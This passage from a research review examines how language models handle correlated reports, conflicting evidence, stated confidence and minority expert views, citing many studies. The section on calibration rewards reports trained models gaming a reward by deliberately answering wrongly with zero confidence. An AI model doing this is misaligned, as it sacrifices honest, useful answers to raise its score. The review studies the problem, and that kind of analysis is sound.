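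For three agreeing reports, the right weight was 1.70 when the dependence was "moderate" and 1.27 when it was "high". Opus used 1.86 and 1.36, and Sol used 1.71 and 1.23, so both discounted by about the right amount from a verbal description alone. Haiku barely distinguished the two levels, with weights of 2.3 and 2.2. However, the prompt told the models that reports from one source could be correlated, so they didn't have to infer this.

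### Two papers on one trial

Medical papers are useful for testing that missing step, because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, built test cases from real papers. One case concerns the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model first receives the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

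They asked about these papers in two ways, in separate conversations. In the recognition task, the model saw both additions and had to pick the one that offered independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it saw the original report with one addition and judged how well the evidence supported the claim. Its answer included a field for whether the addition was independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked the right paper in all 10 recognition calls for each of the three original cases on shared origin. But in the aggregation task, it marked the second paper on the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 calls for each case. It made this mistake with papers that had their own titles, analyses and publication numbers. It handled exact repeats and empty updates correctly in all 45 calls across nine cases, so it wasn't treating everything as new.

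Telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial before judging the claim stopped it from treating a second paper on the same trial as independent evidence. In two later cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, it made this mistake in 4 out of 5 calls without the instruction and in none with it. With the instruction, it still counted the separate trial as independent every time. The same instruction worked for Ministral 3 8B on lung cancer, but Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B made the mistake in every call with or without it.

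The grouped prompt also added labels identifying each trial, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the labels. Another case suggests that the instruction matters. When Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 papers on septic shock without the group label, but told it that a second report from the same trial is not independent, it handled all 20 calls correctly.

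The evidence is thin because only five cases test shared origin on its own. Repeating a call five times shows how stable an answer is, but it does not show how often the problem occurs across medicine. The researchers also could not score many of the smaller models' answers because the format was invalid.

I also doubt that the result shows as much about confidence as it seems to. The recognition prompt defines independent evidence as coming from a different study, trial or group of participants. The printed aggregation prompt doesn't define it, so GPT-5.5 may have interpreted "independent corroboration" as support from another paper. The researchers also deliberately based their main measure on the independent corroboration field instead of the model's numerical support score, because a second paper can add real detail about a trial. GPT-5.5 clearly misdescribed the evidence, but this doesn't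 show how much too high its stated confidence was.

### Reprints and rewrites in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found the same problem in news. Their program linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles.

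They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share the models accepted with different reports in the prompt.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
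| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The note made no significant difference to the two small models, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to zero. The rate should have returned to 64%, because three reprints of one story carry the same evidence as one report. The forced choice between true and false exaggerates this effect. When the model could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with a single report and for all claims with three reprints and the note. Still, as with Opus and Sol, a warning about shared origin led a capable model to discard evidence it should have kept.

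The small models were influenced by the apparent number of outlets as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Relying on the number of outlets is reasonable if outlets do their own reporting, but it fails when the same report is reprinted under different outlets' names.

### Grouping reports before the model reads them

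Developers can group reports by origin before a model sees them, instead of relying on instructions. How they group the reports affects the model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four 40-word passages from one document either as one record or as four, keeping the words and their order the same. In four small open models, dividing the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

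Part of this effect came from the extra headers and separators around the four records. When Liu and colleagues kept the layout and length constant and changed only how many slots held text, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but remained positive in all 16 comparisons.

When the records' wording varies more, it is less certain whether presenting them separately raises or lowers their influence. In another experiment, four passages in different styles restated one advertising brief for an invented product. Presenting them separately increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. Order could matter even more, as with Qwen3 8B, where merging four independent product reports lowered their influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the other.

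Liu and colleagues recommend merging reports with a shared origin into one record, removing exact copies but keeping whatever else each report adds. Using only the earliest report would discard those additions. In their tests, a record with all four passages from a document had 3 to 30 points more influence than a record with just one. The method depends on correct grouping, because if independent reports are merged by mistake, their separate support can be lost.

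That is a serious limit for news. Metales and colleagues checked a detector based on shared wording and found that it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. They added a second detector that checks whether a later article contains any new names. When both detectors were used to group reports and phi4 saw only one report per group, it accepted 9% of falsehoods spread by copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Without grouping, it had accepted between 57% and 67%. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The second detector recognised only 17% of real articles that human journalists had based on the same source.

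Papers that report the same clinical trial are easier to identify, because most trials have a registration number that their publications cite. A program can group papers by that number without comparing their wording.

### Why exact arithmetic doesn't carry over to real papers

Opus and Sol handled shared origin almost perfectly in the puzzles, while GPT-5.5 treated two papers on one trial as independent in the medical aggregation task. The main difference between the tasks is that the puzzle prompts include a warning that reports from one source can share errors, followed by a request for a calculation. In the medical task, the model has to judge how well some papers support a claim, and to consider without being prompted whether they describe the same trial.

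GPT-5.5 could identify the shared trial when asked and discount the second paper when told the rule, but it did not connect the two unprompted. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with track records, which some models identified correctly and then ignored. The missing numbers seem to matter less, because Opus and Sol did well with words such as "moderate". This explanation is still partly a guess, because the studies used different models and nobody has given Opus or Sol the medical papers.

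People have a similar difficulty. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from several computer-generated signals. Some participants saw each signal separately. Others saw one signal directly and each of the others only as an average with the first. If computer A gives 40 and computers B, C and D each give 20, the best estimate is 25. Someone in the second group sees 40, 30, 30 and 30. Averaging these gives 32.5, which is too high because all four numbers include A's signal.

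Many participants made this mistake, although most had the mathematical skill to avoid it. Others corrected for the overlap. Drawing participants' attention to the underlying signals changed their estimates substantially. As with GPT-5.5, the main difficulty was recognizing how to approach the problem, not solving it.

An obvious remedy is to have a model list which trial each paper reports before it judges the claim. Krishna and colleagues did not test this, since the model assessed the evidence without seeing its own recognition answers. Their results suggest it might work for GPT-5.5, but probably not for Qwen3 4B. In one case, Qwen marked the second paper as independent every time, even though the researchers had told it that both papers came from the same trial.

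## Does the confidence a model states reflect the disagreement it has seen?

The puzzles about shared origin had exact answers, so a model could calculate how confident to be. Ordinary documents rarely allow this, so readers depend on the model to tell them how much the documents disagree. In 2022, Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found that contradictions among retrieved passages barely changed the confidence of question-answering systems. The confidence of more recent models does change, but often by the wrong amount.

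### Confidence when the evidence is mixed

Kim and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about science, trivia and arithmetic. Each question came with no evidence, a correct passage, a false version of that passage, or the correct passage plus negations of half its sentences. These are GPT-4o's results on the science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
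|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| False version | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Correct passage plus contradictions | 97.7% | 90.5% |

The contradictions lowered GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy by only one percentage point each, so the model apparently distinguished the true sentences from the false ones, and most of its confidence was justified. On arithmetic, false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

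Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. They measured a model's confidence as the higher of the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The figures are averages over six open models.

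| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Right page | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Wrong page | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Right page, then wrong page | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
| Wrong page, then right page | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

When the models saw the wrong page as well as the right one, their confidence fell by about 5 or 6 points, depending on the order, while their accuracy fell by 9 or 20 points. The models therefore lowered their confidence in response to the disagreement, but not by enough.

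Four of the six models became more certain when the right page was added before a wrong page they had first seen alone. This can be reasonable, because someone who leans towards "yes" may drop to about 50% after reading a page against it, then become more certain again after reading one in favour. The effect of order is harder to defend, since reversing the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers.

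Low confidence was also a poor indicator that an answer was wrong. When the models saw only the wrong page, restricting them to the questions they were most confident about slightly lowered their accuracy. Han and colleagues got better results by combining confidence with a detector trained to recognise confidently wrong answers. However, they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, and detectors did much worse on arrangements they weren't trained on. A user who doesn't know whether the retrieved pages are misleading can't choose the right detector.

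Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, asked five models to check claims against evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical papers) and Google. In their plots, confidence was highest when the three sources led to the same verdict and lowest when they led to three different ones. But the models weren't responding to disagreement, because they judged each source separately, without seeing the evidence from the other two. The result suggests that when one source has clear evidence, the others tend to agree with it, perhaps because some claims are easier to check.

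Both of these studies used token probabilities, which can move differently from stated confidence. In one conversational test of Qwen2.5-7B in *Not One Belief* (2026), the likelihood of the answer rose but stated confidence did not on 172 of 200 questions. Stated confidence fell on 51 of those 172.

### Contested claims in written reports

Most answers make many claims and give a percentage for few of them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a text asserts something its own sources dispute. A language model splits the text into small claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second score is the average share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim. A document that supports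 only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so a claim that mentions both views may not be scored as contested.

Three models received web pages on 100 contentious questions and wrote a three-paragraph report on each. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in their reports were contested. Adding an instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this to between 50% and 52%. More detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out conflicts helped no more and made Qwen3-32B's score worse.

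The score can be unfair to a careful report. If a model writes that one study found a benefit and another found none, the program may extract two claims, each contradicted by the other study. Contested claims also usually had more documents supporting them than contradicting them. In the basic reports by GPT-5.4-Mini, contradicting documents made up, on average, at most about 28% of the documents that either supported or contradicted a contested claim. A model can be right to state such a claim firmly if the few contradicting documents are unreliable, but the score treats all documents alike. The score is therefore better for finding where a report may be overconfident than for measuring how overconfident it is.

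Telling a model about specific conflicts was more useful than telling it to hedge. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions, showed them which claims the documents disputed, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. On questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of wrong answers and changed fewer than 4% of right answers to wrong ones. In one case, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it is illegal too.

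### Where a conflict disappears

A report can also sound certain because its writer never saw the contrary evidence. This can happen when a lead model sends other models to read documents and writes a report from their summaries. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two documents might give different revenue for the same company and year. Using three fairly small commercial models, the researchers then followed both figures in each conflict from the files to the final report.

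| Stage | One model does everything | Lead may use helpers | Lead must rely on helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures read by someone | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reach the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both figures appear in the report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Report flags the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Mandatory helpers found the most conflicting pairs but passed along only about a third of them. A helper who reads one revenue figure has no reason to think it is disputed if another helper has the document with the conflicting figure. The final report flagged 34% of the conflicts when one helper read both figures, but only 10% when two helpers read one each.

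Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. A model working alone saw both figures for half the conflicts, yet flagged only 16%. When a lead model that relied on helpers received both figures, it flagged 72% of the conflicts if one helper had supplied both, but 17% if they came from different helpers. The researchers did not control which helper read what, so some of these differences may reflect how hard particular conflicts were to spot. They also did not measure stated confidence, but a reader who sees only one revenue figure cannot tell that the files disagree.

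Recording the disagreement before answering may help. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. The types include outdated information, misinformation and conflicting opinions. Naming the type matters because an outdated figure needs replacing, while a conflict of opinion needs a description of both sides. On a refusal score from 0 to 1 that penalises both unnecessary and missed refusals, the trained models scored at least 0.826 and the untrained ones at most 0.429. With a short prompt, training on answers alone worked less well. The refusal scores show that the trained models are better at recognising evidence that can't support an answer, but they don't establish that the models' confidence reflects the conflict when they do answer.

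### Why later training makes models overconfident

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. The trained models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Reward models, which score answers during training, may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

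Training for reasoning has a simpler flaw. Its usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by sounding certain about a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = C - (q-C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives an expected reward of

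p - (p-q)² - p(1-p) = p² - (p-q)²

As before, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The new term, p², grows with p, so the model also does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second incentive is easy to destroy. A model scored only on calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0%. This table shows the best expected reward for different chances of being right:

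| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier score only | 0 | -0.21 | -0.25 | -0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0 | -0.12 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 0 | -0.31 | -0.19 | 0.57 |

Under the last two rules, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets more reward on average by deliberately answering wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on questions about a set of passages, some of which lacked needed information. With a reward for correctness alone, it answered 21% of the hard questions correctly. Subtracting the Brier score from that reward once left accuracy at 20%, but subtracting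 it twice cut accuracy to 10%, and subtracting the logarithmic loss cut it to 2%. The trained model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same two rewards had little effect on one set of mathematics problems.

With the right reward, the method works well on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. Its calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 for a model given ordinary reasoning training, and the two models were almost equally accurate. On six other sets of questions, its error rose to 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the original model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

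These experiments mostly teach a model to notice missing information or its own difficulty with a problem. Removing paragraphs left gaps in the evidence, but nobody added a credible document with the opposite answer. A natural next experiment would use the same reward with documents that contradict each other, including some that share an origin.

### Can settled questions teach confidence about disputed ones?

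Calculating the reward requires knowing which answer is right. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, but *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) warns that methods built on this assumption don't transfer directly to tasks where people disagree.

As in the ferry example, good overall calibration can hide the problem. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and is right on 94% of the 900 settled questions but only 54% of the 100 disputed ones. It is right 900 times in all, as its confidence implies, but is far too confident about the disputed questions.

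*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares models' calibration on educational scoring decisions where three trained people agreed with those where they disagreed. Claude Haiku's calibration error was 5 points when the three were unanimous and 21 when they split two to one. Gemini Lite's rose from 7 to 37 and GPT Nano's from 9 to 18. Part of this increase may come from the answer key, which counts the majority's decision as correct. A model that gives low confidence to a mistaken majority decision therefore looks badly calibrated.

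As in pretraining, a proper score rewards an accurate forecast of the label, so using expert opinion as the answer key changes what the model is rewarded for predicting. If 70% of experts accept a theory and training picks one expert at random as the judge each time, the model scores best on average by stating 70% confidence. If the majority view always counts as correct, it scores best by stating 100%. Either number can differ from the probability that the theory is true.

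Calibration on questions with known answers is useful evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes, but it doesn't show much about how the model weighs two schools of researchers who disagree about the same evidence. Disputes that have since been settled would make a better test, provided that the model is given only the evidence available at the time. However, the disputes that get settled may be the easier ones.

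### Two kinds of 50%

A stated probability of 50% doesn't show how much it should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. If every possible bias was equally likely at first, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the chance rises to 51% for the first and 80% for the second.

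For a claim that is simply true or false, a stated credence can leave out whether the evidence conflicts or is absent. If ten independent studies, each with a reliability of 0.9, split five against five, their weights cancel out and the credence stays at 50%. One further report would then move it exactly as far as if there had been no studies. But if the studies were all that reliable, they would split evenly only about 0.15% of the time, so the split is a strong sign that some are less reliable than they appear or that they are measuring different things. The model should tell the reader this, and if there are no studies, it should say that nobody has looked.

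Refusing to answer doesn't distinguish these cases either, and most models in *Whose Facts Win?* rarely did so. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with almost none. Readers need to know which the model is doing, because its stated confidence is about the evidence in the first case and about the guess in the second.

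### Stating a range

Some philosophers and statisticians represent weak or conflicting evidence with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities rather than single values. A set is often summarised by its lowest and highest values. When new evidence arrives, a person updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule. Someone with a credence of 30% to 70% would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and would sell one for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, the set doesn't determine what to do.

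Ranges suit some problems in combining sources. When two reports agree, like Bara's, someone with no idea how likely it is that one copied the other can report "70% if one is a copy, 84% if they are independent". Hill's pooling rule likewise keeps track of how confident sources are in their probabilities.

The main objection concerns decisions. In 2010 Adam Elga described two bets, offered one right after the other:

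- The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But if a person's credence ranges from 30% to 70%, each bet has an expected loss of $2.50 at one end of the range. If she follows a cautious rule and accepts only bets that are favourable at every probability in the range, she will reject both. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. Elga concludes that rational credences must be precise.

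A defender of ranges can reply that the person offered the two bets should judge them together or use a less cautious decision rule. Judging them together requires her to let earlier offers affect later choices, which seems reasonable when she knows about both. The objection does show that a range needs a decision rule. It matters less for a language model that informs a reader, since the model can give a single best estimate for decisions and a range showing how far reasonable assumptions could move that estimate.

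Choosing the width of the range is difficult in practice, because replacing "50%" with "30% to 70%" means defending two numbers instead of one. A very cautious range can also become useless. If someone starts with a range that includes every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, they will still have that whole range after any amount of inconclusive evidence. The rewards described above score only a single number, so they don't train a model to choose how wide its range should be.

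### The IPCC's separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes the evidence in words before giving any probability. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the system in a guidance note in 2010. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they grade agreement as low, medium or high. Together these grades inform a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which is not a probability. For likelihood, the authors use a separate scale:

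| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors generally use this scale only when their confidence is high or very high. A model that has to give a number could relax that condition and still state the grades. For the ten split studies, it could write, "About 50%. There is plenty of evidence, but good studies contradict each other." For the question nobody has studied, it could write, "There is almost no evidence, so 50% is only a starting point." Under the guidance, evidence is most robust when it comes from several independent lines of work, so forty news stories based on one press release shouldn't count as robust.

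Models may be worse at grading the uncertainty of an estimate than at stating a probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of probability estimates and asked for one term for the likelihood of an event and another for the uncertainty of the estimate. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its terms were on average within about 8 points of the reference values. For uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Most models used phrases such as "somewhat certain" even when the researchers told them directly how concentrated the estimates were.

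That test may exaggerate the weakness. Even in its most uncertain cases, the estimates typically differed from their average by only about 7 percentage points, so there was little reason to use words like "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They did not test whether models can grade a set of conflicting papers, which would also require judging the papers' quality and whether they share an origin.

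Readers can also misinterpret stated confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that people with weak numerical skills often misread probabilities, and that people interpret the same verbal description very differently. Expert panels and the public also differ in what they take such words to mean. Giving the number next to the word at least shows readers what the writer meant.

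Readers can also mistake one scale for another. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer. The category describes how strong the evidence is, but many people thought it described how large the risk is, and the announcement caused widespread alarm. A model that writes "robust evidence" next to a probability could cause the same confusion unless it says which claim the evidence supports.

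## How do models represent minority scholarly views?

Suppose historians disagree about why people abandoned a medieval town. An old guidebook blamed a flood, and most websites still repeat that. Recent work on soil and tax records has persuaded most specialists that people left because the harvests failed. A few specialists think raiders burned the town, and some popular websites blame energy lines under the market square.

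| Explanation | Specialists who accept it | Documents that state it |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 25% | 60% |
| Crop failure | 65% | 10% |
| Raid | 10% | 5% |
| Energy lines | 0% | 25% |

The raid theory is a minority scholarly view because a minority of qualified researchers hold it. The crop failure theory is common among experts but rare in the text a model learns from. The energy lines theory is a fringe view because it has almost no qualified support, however many websites mention it.

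A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would assign 10% to crop failure and 25% to energy lines. Giving extra weight to rare views wouldn't fix this, since many fringe views are rare too. Telling a neglected expert view from a fringe one requires information about what experts think.

Representing minority views also requires deciding who the experts are. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey recorded the positions of 1,785 philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, report that 77.8% of its specialists in philosophy of religion endorse theism, compared with about 17% of other philosophers. Whether theism is a minority view therefore depends on which group is counted. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers may also be more likely to choose the field, in which case their agreement is little evidence of the arguments'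 strength. A model can report both figures and mention this possible selection effect.

### Simulated philosophers

Researchers can measure how a model represents minority views by comparing its answers with a survey of experts, recording which positions an answer mentions, or checking which papers it cites. For their survey comparison, Shi and Haupt gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they studied, and asked the models to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would.

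Answers were scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The variance in answers to a question averaged 0.062 among real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among simulated ones, depending on the model. On 10 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models produce an artificial consensus.

The lower variance is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose 70 of 100 philosophers accept a view, and nothing in their profiles shows which 70. The best single guess for each of them is "accept". A model that makes this guess 100 times shows no variance, even if it would correctly estimate the split at 70 to 30 when asked. Shi and Haupt set the models to always pick the most probable answer, which encourages such uniform guesses.

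Best guesses also exaggerate real differences between groups. If 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers accept a view, guessing each person's most likely answer turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. This may explain why specialists in ancient philosophy were 69 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason in the models' predictions, compared with 26 points in the full survey.

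Other results are harder to explain this way. In four of the models, simulated philosophers of biology were on average 43 points more likely than other simulated philosophers to think that personal identity is biological, although the full survey found no significant difference. The models seem to have inferred the view from the name of the specialism. When Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on real philosophers' answers, the relationships between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the number of questions on which all its simulated philosophers agreed rose from 7 to 15.

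Asking for degrees of agreement would lose less information than asking for a single position. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) uses a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with statements about scientific realism from 0% to 100%. A more direct test would be to ask a model what share of a field holds each view and compare its estimates with the survey.

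### Models and economists

Researchers can compare models' own answers with surveys of economists. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, asked 15 models to respond as an expert academic economist to 885 propositions that panels of leading economists had already voted on. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time.

A high score on this measure doesn't show that a model represents minority views well. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, even if it contained no information about other views. Individual economists typically gave the most common answer only 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often than that.

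The next table compares all the answers. It leaves out the 18% of cases in which an economist gave no opinion, because the models did not have that option.

| Answer | Economists | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Agreement and strong agreement together add up to 57% for economists and 60% for models, but the models almost never agreed strongly. The models were uncertain half as often as the economists and reported more confidence, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8.

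The models' answers were further from the economists' most common answer when the economists were divided. As with the educational scoring decisions, part of this effect comes from treating the most common answer as the only correct one.

A fall in stated confidence is a better sign that a model has detected a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 25 percentage points for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, while Grok 4.1's fell by only 7.

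Gürdal and Torul also found that, after allowing for the content of the questions, 13 of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour government intervention. Thirteen also agreed more with Nobel laureates, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Giving laureates more weight may be reasonable, but a prize for work on auctions is weak evidence of good judgement on trade policy.

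### Asking several models

Asking several models doesn't reliably bring out minority views. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to a range of models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes his finding that the models often agree with each other "even when the philosophers tend to disagree". A reader who gets the same answer from three models may therefore think the question is more settled than it is.

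Differences between models can be misleading too, because one model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 119 positions and eight models, therefore compares how often two models differ with how often two runs of the same model differ.

Economic forecasts show that a model can be accurate on average without reflecting the range of human opinion. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a model that played many different forecasters was often about as accurate as a human panel, but the middle half of its forecasts typically spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, compared with at least 0.17 for the human panel. The range of opinion narrowed less in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), where simulated finance chiefs disagreed about 25% less than real ones. These studies simulated forecasters and finance chiefs rather than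 scholars, but the same problem would arise with a simulated panel of historians.

### What counts as a minority in superconductivity?

Many fields have no survey of their experts, so researchers have tried to estimate opinion from published papers. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) did this for superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists have long disagreed about why some of them superconduct at unusually high temperatures.

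Cheng and colleagues started with about 180,000 papers from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the abstracts and scored each paper's support for nine possible mechanisms from 0 to 5. It found 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism, and these supported 1.8 on average. Magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the crystal lattice and strong interactions between electrons had the most support.

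How explanations of superconductivity rank depends on the material. Papers on copper-based superconductors (cuprates) often favour magnetic fluctuations or strong interactions between electrons, while the discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride strengthened the case for lattice vibrations. Averaging across materials can therefore give a figure that is wrong for all of them. Suppose 10% of 800 papers on one material favour lattice vibrations, as do 90% of 100 papers on another. The combined share is 19%, which makes lattice vibrations look like a minority view even for the second material.

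The ranking also changes over time. Lattice vibrations were the dominant explanation for superconductivity in the early literature, but after the discovery of cuprate superconductors in the 1980s, researchers split between several mechanisms. A model trained on seventy years of papers could easily present an old majority view as the current one.

Cheng and colleagues also tried giving some papers more weight than others:

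new score ∝ old score × citations × average of e^(-0.05 × age of each technique in years)

A paper with 1,000 citations counts a hundred times as much as one with 10. A technique introduced twenty years ago has a weight of 0.37, and one introduced sixty years ago has a weight of 0.05. With these weights, a mechanism involving waves of electric charge gained support in cuprates.

For pure elements, support shifted away from the conventional explanation, lattice vibrations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations. But the shift could also be an artefact, because physicists have little reason to keep publishing on a question they consider settled, and even less reason to apply the newest techniques to it.

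The method measures support in prominent papers, which can differ from support among physicists. A laboratory that publishes thirty papers counts thirty times, and keeping only the most cited papers may remove minority views before the count begins. The program also can't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. The scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts, and somewhat more when they used other OpenAI models. The procedure is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't establish that the scores match what physicists believe.

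Cheng and colleagues stress that a mechanism with few papers isn't necessarily wrong, and that frequency in the literature can't show which theory is true. They add that complete agreement is hard to reach even among themselves. On a question like this, a model should specify the material and period it is discussing before it calls any view a minority one.

### Few papers in favour is not evidence against

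Checking which papers an answer cites can reveal whether a model has relied on one school of thought. But an answer can cite a paper without describing its argument fairly, and which papers it cites also depends on what a search returned.

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, show that a model's verdicts can depend heavily on how its sources are found. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims in molecular biology that expert curators had either accepted or rejected. It agreed with the curators on 60.3% of the claims when it saw one relevant abstract that experts had chosen, and on 52.2% when it saw five that a search had returned. In both cases, it too often treated a lack of support as a refutation.

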